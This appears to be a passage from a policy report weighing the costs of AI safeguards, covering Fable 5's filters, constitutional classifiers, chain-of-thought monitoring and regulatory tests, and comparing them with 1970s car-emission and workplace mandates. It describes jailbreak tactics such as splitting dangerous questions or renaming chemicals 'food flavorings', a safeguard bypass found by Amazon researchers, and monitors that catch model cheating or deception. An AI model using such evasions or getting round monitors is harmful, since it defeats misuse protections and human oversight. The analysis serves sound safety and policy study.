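Averages can also hide a large loss for a few users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of the first Fable, released in June 2026. The safeguards lowered its overall Vals Index score only from 75.14 to 74.92, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers. The loss in ordinary use would be smaller, because the weaker model can answer many of the blocked questions. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days, a loss of privacy that no test score includes.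 Some testers withheld confidential questions because of this requirement.

Biologists lost the most from the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. An update in August cut the number of requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, which mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. So the vaccine researcher who loses a useful assistant is a real case. Anthropic lets verified researchers apply for versions with looser safeguards to address this.

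Anthropic blocked so much because the alternative was to delay the model's release for "weeks or months" while it improved the filters. Developers can often shorten a delay by accepting a greater loss of capability, or the reverse, so a study that measures only one of them understates the alignment tax.

The same launch also diverted staff and interrupted service. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic suspended both versions until 1 July. It then added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

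Programmers gave up some convenience, possibly for very little added safety. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the incident, found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

### Filters that became cheaper

Fable's filters are classifiers, small AI systems that read a conversation and judge whether it is dangerous. In Anthropic's first published design, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the main model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the two classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase is only about 19 conversations, so the true figure could be from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

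In return, the model became much harder to misuse. The filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that uses less computing. Attackers had learned to hide a dangerous exchange by splitting the question into pieces or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings". The researchers first built a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, which resisted attacks better but used 50% more computing than the earlier pair of classifiers.

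They then cut the cost by using a cheap classifier to screen everything and an expensive one to check only the conversations it flagged as suspicious. Later they replaced the cheap classifier with a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes on about 5.5% of traffic to the expensive classifier.

The final system uses 3.5% as much computing as the 2025 design. That design added 23.7%, so the new one adds about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1%. People paid to attack the new system spent more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

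In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests, and compared with that version, the drop is closer to a third.

These figures leave out the researchers' salaries and the months of development. They also cover only filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a filter for another danger would cause further refusals. When used alone, the probe flagged harmless science questions more often than the other classifiers did, so scientists probably get a disproportionate share of the refusals.

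The cost of a classifier depends heavily on how strictly the developer sets it. Similar classifiers refused one request in 2,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but blocked nearly all biology requests on Fable 5 at its launch. A regulator cannot usefully estimate that cost without specifying how much danger the classifier has to catch.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that this works much better than monitoring only a model's actions and answers, and that it works better when the model reasons at greater length.

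The cost comes from running models in a way that makes them easier to monitor. A large model can do more of its thinking in internal calculations that nobody can read. A smaller model can often match it by writing out more steps. OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about a hundred times the computing of the smallest, and compared them at equal levels of ability. The smaller models with longer reasoning were easier to monitor but needed more computing for each answer. If a developer used that extra computing on the larger model instead, the larger model would perform slightly better. OpenAI calls this sacrifice the "monitorability tax" and says developers may have to accept it as they use models for higher-stakes work.

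OpenAI did not count the extra time users would wait for the longer reasoning. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. It also measured ability on mathematics, science and coding tasks similar to those in training, so the tax may be larger on unfamiliar work.

OpenAI also tested a cheaper approach: asking the model follow-up questions after it answers, such as whether it did anything "sketchy". The model's reasoning in response gives the monitor more evidence. A developer could keep costs down by doing this only for suspicious cases, as with the two-stage filter.

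### Safety training that damages reasoning

The largest measured losses come from a study of small open models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step, and trained it further on 1,000 safety examples. One set taught the model to refuse harmful questions almost immediately, and the other, SafeChain, included long reasoning about safety. They measured the model's accuracy on mathematics and science questions, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

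| Stage of training | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The immediate refusals made the model very safe but lowered its accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. On another model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy on science questions by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

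These losses are probably larger than a frontier developer would accept. The extra training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, and a company with more time and data would use gentler methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that freezes the parts of the model most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) first trains a model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that can be checked automatically. It is designed to make the model safer with no loss of general ability. The results of Huang and colleagues are therefore better evidence that careless safety training causes large losses than that such losses are unavoidable.

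### What the risk reduction is worth

None of these studies shows how much a safeguard lowers the probability of a catastrophe. The value of cutting the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% depends on how many people want to build a weapon and how many of them would succeed with the model's help.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) avoids this problem by asking how much society as a whole should spend. He starts from the $10 million that American agencies use for the value of a life. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

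Spending cannot remove all the risk, so Jones uses this formula for what remains:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is the amount spent and α is how quickly the spending works. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Without counting future generations, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes.

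| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future generations count, modestly | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

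The percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but treats ten years of income as a single unit, so each life counts about ten times too much.

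With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would return only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend would be zero. The 15.8% figure would be right if the risk were 10%, and 8.3% would be right if it were 5%. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, but these were not limited to the next ten years. The case for heavy spending therefore depends on the risk being several times higher than Jones's baseline.

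Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, without any special weight on future generations. Such arguments can support a larger total budget, but they don't show whether a regulator should require a particular filter, because Jones's figure for how well spending works is an assumption about safety work in general.

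### Safety thresholds based on expected harm

Some researchers have tried to estimate the harm from particular misuses. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want to put the companies' differently worded danger thresholds on a common scale. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

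The researchers estimate the harm with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make a million attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $100,000. The yearly harm is $1 billion. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the harm becomes $3 billion, so AI adds $2 billion. The researchers then scale the result by how widely the developer releases the model. If releasing it only to vetted customers cuts criminals' access to a tenth, AI adds $0.2 billion.

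For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and compare the harm an AI model would add with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53. Under their central assumptions, a model that can carry out a complete attack would stay below $1 billion only if restrictions cut its exposure to about 1.5% of what full public access would give. That implies about $67 billion of added harm a year if anyone could use the model.

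The share of public exposure that the developer could allow is inversely proportional to the starting estimate, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The share is about 7.5% at the low end and 0.75% at the high end. Using the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024 would raise it to about 45%, though reported losses are certainly too low.

The estimated chance that an attack succeeds is also very sensitive to the success rate assumed for each stage, because every stage must work. An attack with six stages succeeds 26% of the time if each stage works 80% of the time, and 53% of the time if each works 90% of the time, so a modest error at each stage can double the estimate. The researchers chose many of these inputs themselves and present the results as an illustration. They also acknowledge that they compare a yearly total with a legal threshold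 meant for a single incident.

For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. Anthropic's broadest filters address this danger, so a regulator using this method would have the least help where the safeguards burden users most.

One of their proposals does not depend on the dollar figures. It would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 had done so in these tests, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. An inspector could check whether a model has crossed this threshold without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

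A threshold based on expected harm is a risk-only test, so it does not include the model's value to companies that would use it to find and fix their own security flaws. A regulator could add those benefits, but the test would then be a cost-benefit test.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A frontier developer earns $50 billion a year and spends $10 billion running its models. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Safeguard A is a set of filters that adds 20% to running costs, close to the overhead of the 2025 classifiers, or $2 billion a year. It breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.8%. A later version adds 1%, or $0.1 billion a year, and breaks even at a cut of 0.01 points.

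Nobody knows how much A reduces the risk. Experts' estimates range from 0.001 points to 1 point. The table shows whether each test would require A, assuming a disproportion factor of ten for the gross-disproportion test.

| Cut in yearly risk (percentage points) | Expected loss avoided per year | Cost-benefit test | Gross-disproportion test | Feasibility test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $10 million | No | No | Yes |
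| 0.01 | $100 million | No | No | Yes |
| 0.1 | $1 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Measure A passes the cost-benefit test if it cuts the risk by more than 0.2 points. Under gross disproportion, the developer may refuse A only if it cuts the risk by less than 0.02 points. The feasibility verdict doesn't depend on the size of the cut, provided the regulator has already shown that the risk is significant. A costs 4% of revenue, which is above the level at which OSHA looks more closely, but the developer still has $38 billion left after running its models and would not close.

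A cost-benefit analyst could average the four estimates in the table. If all four are equally likely, the average cut is 0.28 points, worth $2.8 billion, and A passes. If the highest estimate has only a 10% chance of being right and the others 30% each, the average cut is 0.13 points, worth $1.3 billion, and A fails. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight the analyst gives the most worried expert's estimate.

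Whether A passes the test also depends on the value assigned to the catastrophe. At $10 million a life, $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion, and A would then pass even at the lowest estimate in the table.

The later version is much easier to judge. It passes the cost-benefit test at any cut above 0.01 points, and even at 0.001 points its cost is ten times its benefit, which is at the limit of gross disproportion. It costs 0.2% of revenue, so it is affordable.

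### Where each test goes wrong

If A cuts the risk by only 0.001 points, the feasibility test requires the developer to spend $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. The test can also require the wrong version. Suppose A cuts the risk by 0.51 points and the later version cuts it by 0.50. If the developer can afford either, it has to install A, which costs $1.9 billion more and adds only $100 million in expected benefit. Anthropic's newer filters were both cheaper and harder to break, but the safer measure will not always be the cheaper one.

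The feasibility test can also reject a measure whose benefits exceed its cost. Suppose the developer could delay its next model to finish safety work, which would cost $40 billion and cut the risk by 5 points. The expected benefit is $50 billion, so the delay passes a cost-benefit test by $10 billion. But $40 billion is all the developer has left after running its models, and it must still pay for salaries and training. If investors would not cover the shortfall, the developer might close, and the regulator could not require the delay. Yet the same regulator would have required A at its least effective, when it costs $2 trillion for each point of risk removed, compared with $8 billion for the delay.

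Whether a test requires the delay can depend on who pays for it. If $10 billion of the cost falls on the developer and $30 billion on customers who have to wait, the developer would probably survive, and the feasibility test would require the delay. HSE's version of gross disproportion would count only the $10 billion, while a full cost-benefit analysis would include all $40 billion.

The cost-benefit test is most likely to give the wrong answer because of the burden of proof. A regulator who has to show that A cuts the risk by at least 0.2 points would probably fail, given the range of expert estimates, so A would not be required. If the true reduction is 1 point, the public loses $8 billion a year in net benefits without A, whereas if it is 0.001 points, requiring A wastes about $2 billion a year. With these numbers, a regulator who can't tell which case is true has a good reason to require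 A, but a strict burden of proof would prevent that.

The cost-benefit test also depends on a complete list of costs. The $2 billion covers only computing. If A also blocked biology research worth $3 billion a year, the break-even cut would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 points. An analyst who relied on the developer's accounts would miss the lost research.

The gross disproportion test avoids some of these mistakes by requiring A when the evidence is moderately unfavourable. But it will sometimes make developers spend up to ten dollars for each dollar of benefit. That may be acceptable for one safeguard, though a developer facing twenty such requirements could spend $40 billion on measures that together avoid $4 billion in expected losses.

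A risk-only test leaves out every cost in the example. If the law allowed a yearly risk of 0.1% and the delay cut the new model's risk from 6% to 1%, the developer still could not release the model. Blocking the release would be right only if the model's benefits were worth less than the remaining expected loss of $10 billion.

Cost figures can go out of date quickly. A regulator who expected A to cut the risk by 0.05 points would reject it under a cost-benefit test, because it costs four times its benefit. The later version would pass, with benefits five times its cost. Anthropic made a similar improvement in about a year, though no law required it to. Its first filters used too much computing and refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so it already had a commercial reason to make them cheaper.

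## Car emissions after 1970: forcing new technology by deadline

American carmakers in the 1960s, unlike Anthropic with its filters, had almost no commercial reason to make their product cleaner, because a driver who paid extra for a cleaner car still breathed everyone else's fumes. In 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote that buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars and that the government therefore had to shape the market (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*).

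Rules that waited for the technology had not worked well. California began with such a policy, according to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009). Independent inventors developed four devices, but the carmakers used none of them, and many of the inventors left the field. In 1969 the federal government sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls.

### A 90% cut in five years

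In December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act. From the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the law had allowed in 1970. From 1976, they had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. The EPA turned these percentages into limits in grams per mile that a car had to meet for 50,000 miles, which no production car could do at the time.

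Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, call this strategy "technology forcing". The regulator sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet. Carmakers could use any technology they liked. Congress based the size of the cut on what would make city air healthy, regardless of what engineers then thought feasible, which was close to a risk-only test.

The feasibility test was part of a provision that Senator Howard Baker called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could suspend a limit for one year if the carmakers had tried in good faith to meet it, if they showed that effective technology was not available, and if a suspension was essential to the public interest. The National Academy of Sciences would study the technology independently, and the EPA could not grant a suspension if the Academy found that the technology was ready.

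### The carmakers' case

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) asked for the suspension in spring 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused. The four American companies challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, whose opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) sets out the evidence on both sides.

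Carmakers and their suppliers had tested 500 cars. Only one met the 1975 limits, and none had run the full 50,000 miles. The EPA therefore predicted each car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor", which allows for wear. Suppose a car emits 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. The EPA's average factor for Ford was 0.8, which gives 0.24 grams, below the limit of 0.41. The Academy had used a factor of 2.5, which gives 0.75 grams, nearly twice the limit. A factor below one implies that cars get cleaner as they age, and the EPA never explained why they would.

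The law required carmakers to prove that the technology was unavailable. The court held that their test results met this burden, and that the EPA then had to show that its predictions were reliable. The court reached this view by comparing two possible mistakes. If the EPA wrongly insisted on the limits, carmakers might be unable to sell enough cars, and about one American job in seven depended on the industry. If the EPA wrongly allowed a year's delay, the Academy expected the air to be only slightly dirtier, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than older ones. Strict limits might even make the air dirtier if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones.

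An EPA official had argued at the hearings that the agency could relax a limit that turned out to be impossible, but could hardly tighten one after companies had relied on it. The court replied that relaxing a limit late would penalize Ford, whose technology was ahead of GM's. Cleaner cars drove worse, so if the EPA relaxed the limit at the last minute to help a company that had fallen behind, Ford would have spent money making its cars less pleasant to drive than its competitors'.

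The court sided with the EPA on some points. It let the agency rely on technology that was still in development, and it accepted that the limits could leave customers with fewer models, as long as the industry could meet the basic demand for cars. The court said the "driving preferences of hot rodders" did not outweigh clean air. Similarly, OSHA's rules must allow an industry to survive, even if some of its firms do not.

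### Honda's engine and the catalytic converter

The court sent the case back in February 1973 and gave Ruckelshaus 60 days to decide again. The technology had improved a good deal since his first decision. In his second, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), he noted that three of GM's test cars had met the limits at 50,000 miles and two more had almost done so. A GM witness said the company was on "a very steep learning curve".

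Honda was further ahead. In its CVCC engine, a spark lights a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which then ignites a much thinner mixture in the main cylinder, leaving less pollution in the exhaust. Every Honda that the EPA tested met the 1975 limits "with ease", without any device on the exhaust pipe. Honda also reported that it had modified a small Chevrolet to meet them and improved its fuel economy. So small cars could clearly meet the limits. But Ruckelshaus thought that other companies would need well over five years to re-equip their factories for the engine, and Ford and Chrysler estimated ten.

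The best way to cut emissions from ordinary engines was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system. Its thin platinum coating helps carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons burn to carbon dioxide and water. According to Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible*, a team at Engelhard, a supplier of precious metals, had already made one for forklift trucks, with cars in mind as a later market. Leaded petrol had ruined an experimental converter after 12,000 miles. The EPA removed that obstacle by ordering the oil industry to make almost lead-free petrol generally available by July 1974.

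Ruckelshaus's staff then estimated how many cars would pass the official tests, counting only results in which they had 95% confidence. GM could meet the limits with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors with 26% and Chrysler with none. That came to 66% of the market, which was too little to meet basic demand.

Ruckelshaus worried more about production. The industry would need over ten million converters in the first year, and nobody had mass-produced them. Carmakers had an interest in predicting production problems, but two converter suppliers predicted them too. Ruckelshaus gave the suppliers' evidence weight because a later deadline would cost them sales.

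He granted the suspension but attached conditions. California, with about a tenth of national car sales, got limits strict enough to require converters on all its new cars. The rest of the country got limits about half as high as those for 1974, which he expected most models to meet without converters. Every company would learn to build converters on a small part of its output. But most 1975 cars sold nationwide had them.

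### How much cleaner, and how late

The 1970 Act let the EPA suspend each limit only once. Only Congress could grant further delays, which it did in 1974 and 1977. According to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso's *Innovation and Technology Policy* (2007), the 1977 amendments moved the final deadlines to 1980 for the hydrocarbon limit and 1981 for the carbon monoxide limit, and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides.

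Carmakers met the 1981 limits with the three-way converter, which also breaks down nitrogen oxides. It works well only if the engine gets almost exactly the right mixture of air and fuel, so engineers added a sensor in the exhaust and a small computer to adjust the mixture continuously.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
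| National limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National limits, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California limits, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits, due in 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| National limits, 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

By 1981 the limits were about 95% below the emissions of an uncontrolled car for hydrocarbons, 96% for carbon monoxide and 71% for nitrogen oxides. The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. Congress ordered a further 60% cut in the nitrogen oxide limit by 1994, from 1.0 grams to the original 0.4, 18 years after the first deadline.

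Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's main sponsor, pointed out in 1973 that before Congress passed the Act, the industry had agreed at the White House to reach clean-car goals by 1980. The strict limits therefore took effect at about the time the industry had originally offered. But the industry faced no penalty for breaking that promise, and the interim limits made new cars much cleaner from 1975.

All these figures are for cars in official tests. The Academy doubted that cars in daily use would do as well, and some later models, including Volkswagen's diesels, passed only because their makers cheated.

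### What drivers gave up

The loss of "driveability" in cars is the closest historical match to an AI safety rule that reduces capability. Before catalytic converters, engineers cut pollution mainly by changing how the engine ran. They thinned the fuel mixture soon after a cold start and fed some exhaust gas back into the engine. These changes made cars stall, or hesitate when the driver pressed the accelerator. The National Academy of Sciences thought that cars with the systems planned for 1975 might also use up to 12% more fuel.

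Bresnahan and Yao (1985), in *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards*, put a money value on the performance that cars lost under the standards of 1972 to 1981. For the first standards of the 1970s, this loss exceeded the cost of the pollution equipment and the cost of the extra fuel, so a regulator who counted only those two would have missed the largest cost. The lost biology research in the previous section's worked example is the same kind of cost.

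Bresnahan and Yao found that the loss then shrank as better technology let carmakers improve the quality of their cars again, so the later standards cost much less than people had believed. Because a converter cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, engineers were free to tune the engine to run smoothly. By April 1973 Ruckelshaus had concluded that cars with converters would use at most 3% or 4% more fuel than 1973 models, and probably no extra fuel. He expected the whole 1975 system to cost about $160 more per car than the 1973 one, including $57 for the converter.

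The fear that clean cars would always be bad was wrong. By 1995 a member of the design team for GM's Camaro was crediting federal pollution limits with making the car cleaner, more powerful and more economical ("it's the regs"). That may give the limits too much credit, because cheap electronics would have improved engines anyway.

The drivers who bought the early models still paid for the transition, and nothing guaranteed it would be short. The same could happen with an AI rule. If a regulator had judged filters by what Fable 5 users lost at launch, its estimate would have been out of date within two months.

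### Why it worked as far as it did

Several studies credit the rules with speeding up invention. Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010), in *Forcing technological change*, combined patents with expert interviews, engineering papers and learning curves, and found that the strict standards played an important part in forcing innovation and determining its direction. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, studied patents under the American standards of 1970 to 1998 and found that domestic companies became more innovative relative to foreign ones.

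Patents are better evidence of effort than of results, and there was no unregulated American car industry for comparison. The best available comparison is the airbag rule. In 1970 the federal road-safety agency ordered the same companies to fit automatic crash protection, in practice airbags, to front seats by July 1973. Carmakers fiercely opposed both this rule and the emission rule. The emission rule produced cleaner cars, though late, while the safety programme changed course repeatedly and missed its goals.

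Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to how credible the deadlines were. The road-safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers had good reason to lobby it, whereas the EPA generally needed an act of Congress to postpone its deadlines. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation ignores the details of the technology, because the difficulty of getting carmakers and suppliers to develop a complicated system together also matters. Both explanations are plausible, and one comparison is not enough to distinguish them.

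The EPA's threat to refuse certification had limits too. Carrying it out would have closed a company, and the D.C. Circuit thought the agency would never do that to the industry. Chrysler, the test case, spent about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as GM and Ford did. In 1972 it saved about $5 a car by giving its converter contract to a supplier whose version it had never tried in a car, passing over Engelhard, whose converters had the best test record. Ruckelshaus accepted Chrysler's good faith "with serious reservations", because the opposite finding could have shut the company and put large numbers of innocent people out of work.

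Gerard and Lave (2005) suggest in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* that Chrysler may have doubted that anyone would enforce the Act, according to Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*. *Technology Forcing* (1990), a legal commentary, describes the general problem that companies can count on someone to relieve them when a rule is too strict. Relief came with a tighter interim limit, which kept the pressure on companies. A company that had done nothing still had to halve its 1974 emissions by 1975.

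Outside suppliers also helped. Engelhard, Corning, W. R. Grace and others stood to sell millions of converters or parts for them, so they had a reason to solve the problem and to tell the EPA what was possible. Lee and colleagues found that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took over. But the suppliers were not fully independent, since carmakers were their customers. An Engelhard witness testified that Chrysler had turned the company down partly because of the aggressive evidence Engelhard gave at the 1972 hearings. Ruckelshaus found that account more probable than Chrysler's but could not settle the question.

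The 1970 Act sped up work on a device that already worked on forklifts, the catalytic converter, so engineers also had a direction before the deadline drew near. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely, and one is that companies can see a promising way to comply. California's 1990 requirement for electric cars did not meet that condition, and the state had to scale it back. Kohler and colleagues, in *Technology-forcing policies*, quote Gerard and Lave's warning that "it is not possible to force invention".

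Congress had hoped that the industry would study new kinds of engine, but the short deadline worked against this, because a company with five years to comply would naturally prefer a device it could add to its existing engine. Ruckelshaus called the slowness to pursue alternatives "disturbing and frustrating" and thought that an early start on engines like Honda's would probably have let large numbers of 1975 cars meet the limits.

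The emissions target was a number, in grams per mile, that any competent laboratory could measure. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) notes that the law left the choice of technology open. The EPA and the carmakers argued for a year about how to predict emissions at 50,000 miles, but they agreed on what to measure and on the limit.

### Would a deadline work for AI?

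The biggest difference between car emissions and AI risks is that emissions are easier to measure. A regulator could require that no more than, say, 1% of a standard set of jailbreak attempts succeed. But unlike hydrocarbons, jailbreaks change as attackers look for ways around the defences, so a developer could pass with last year's attacks and fail against this year's. Even an accurate success rate would not show how much the risk of a catastrophe had fallen. Nobody has a test comparable to a tailpipe reading for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

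The comparison fits filters better because a filter, like a converter, is an add-on that already works, and its cost has fallen quickly. A rule that demanded much stronger filters in two years, without saying how to build them, could plausibly succeed. A deadline for reliably supervising models whose work people cannot check would be closer to the electric-car requirement, because there is no early working version to build on, as there was with the converters used on forklifts. Such a deadline could also repeat the side effect of the 1970 Act if developers spent the time adding more filters and left the underlying model unchanged.

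The car and AI industries each consist of a few large companies, which makes them easy to inspect but hard to punish. An AI regulator can use a milder sanction, because a developer that cannot release a new model can keep selling its old one, whereas a carmaker that failed certification would have had nothing to sell the next year. A government is more likely to carry out a milder threat, as the Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 suggest.

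AI regulators would get less help from suppliers than car regulators did. Engelhard could buy a car and test its converter on it, but Anthropic's cheapest filter works inside the model, so an outside company could not build or check a rival version without access that only the developer can give. Regulators would therefore depend heavily on the companies asking for more time to tell them what was feasible. Requiring developers to give qualified outsiders that access would cost little compared with most safeguards, and it could provide independent witnesses like those Ruckelshaus had.

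A court might also rule differently on AI than the D.C. Circuit did on cars in 1973. The D.C. Circuit made the EPA prove its predictions because a year of slightly dirtier air seemed a smaller risk than a halt in car production. For AI, a year without a safeguard against a catastrophe could be the larger risk, and the same reasoning would leave the burden of proof with the developer. Developers also cannot argue that they need two years to prepare, as carmakers did for their factories. Anthropic needed only about three weeks to add the new cybersecurity filter to Fable 5.

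An AI law would still need to allow extensions, since some deadlines will prove impossible to meet. The car case suggests pairing any extension with an interim limit that binds every developer, so that a developer that prepared for the original deadline does not end up with the least capable model on the market. A regulator unsure of a new safeguard could also copy the California phase-in by first requiring the safeguard on a tenth of a model's traffic. Errors, refusals and slow answers would then show up while most users still had the old system.

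## Innovation and cost forecasts under other mandates

Carmakers took about a decade to meet most of the limits that Congress set in 1970. Makers of vinyl chloride, the gas used to produce PVC plastic, met a much steeper cut in 18 months.

### Vinyl chloride and lead

In October 1974, after doctors had linked vinyl chloride to a rare liver cancer, OSHA cut the limit in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 1. No plant had shown that it could reach that level, and the manufacturers and OSHA's own consultant had argued that the limit was infeasible. OSHA gave the industry up to seven years to install the controls and won when manufacturers challenged the rule in court.

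The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), written for Congress, compared eight OSHA rules with what happened afterwards. Vinyl chloride plants mostly made ordinary changes: they fixed leaks, improved ventilation, changed their reactors and automated some jobs. But within a year, a new process for stripping leftover gas out of the plastic was also on the market. It improved both production and air quality, and its developers earned money by licensing it to other companies.

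In 1978, OSHA cut the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. Secondary smelters, which melt down old batteries, had five years to comply. OSHA expected them to adopt a new furnace, the Bergsoe, and later a method that extracts lead with chemicals instead of heat. The only American smelter that used the Bergsoe furnace went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and the chemical method was still "on the horizon" in 1994. By then most plants had not even reached the old limit of 200. Workers' blood lead levels did fall, partly because employers provided respirators and better washing facilities and partly because other rules had reduced lead in the environment.

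The price of lead fell sharply after 1979 and stayed low for most of the 1980s, the EPA imposed expensive rules on the smelters, and OSHA's inspectors tolerated slow progress. The smelters' failure therefore doesn't prove that the technology was impossible. But the vinyl chloride plants had started with a list of known repairs that took them most of the way to compliance, while the smelters had depended on inventions that never became practical.

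### California's electric-car mandate

California's zero-emission vehicle mandate had the same weakness as the lead rule. In 1990 the state's air regulator ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of their California sales emission-free from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. Batteries were heavy and expensive. In 1996, after an expert panel reported that better ones would not be ready in time, the regulator dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002.

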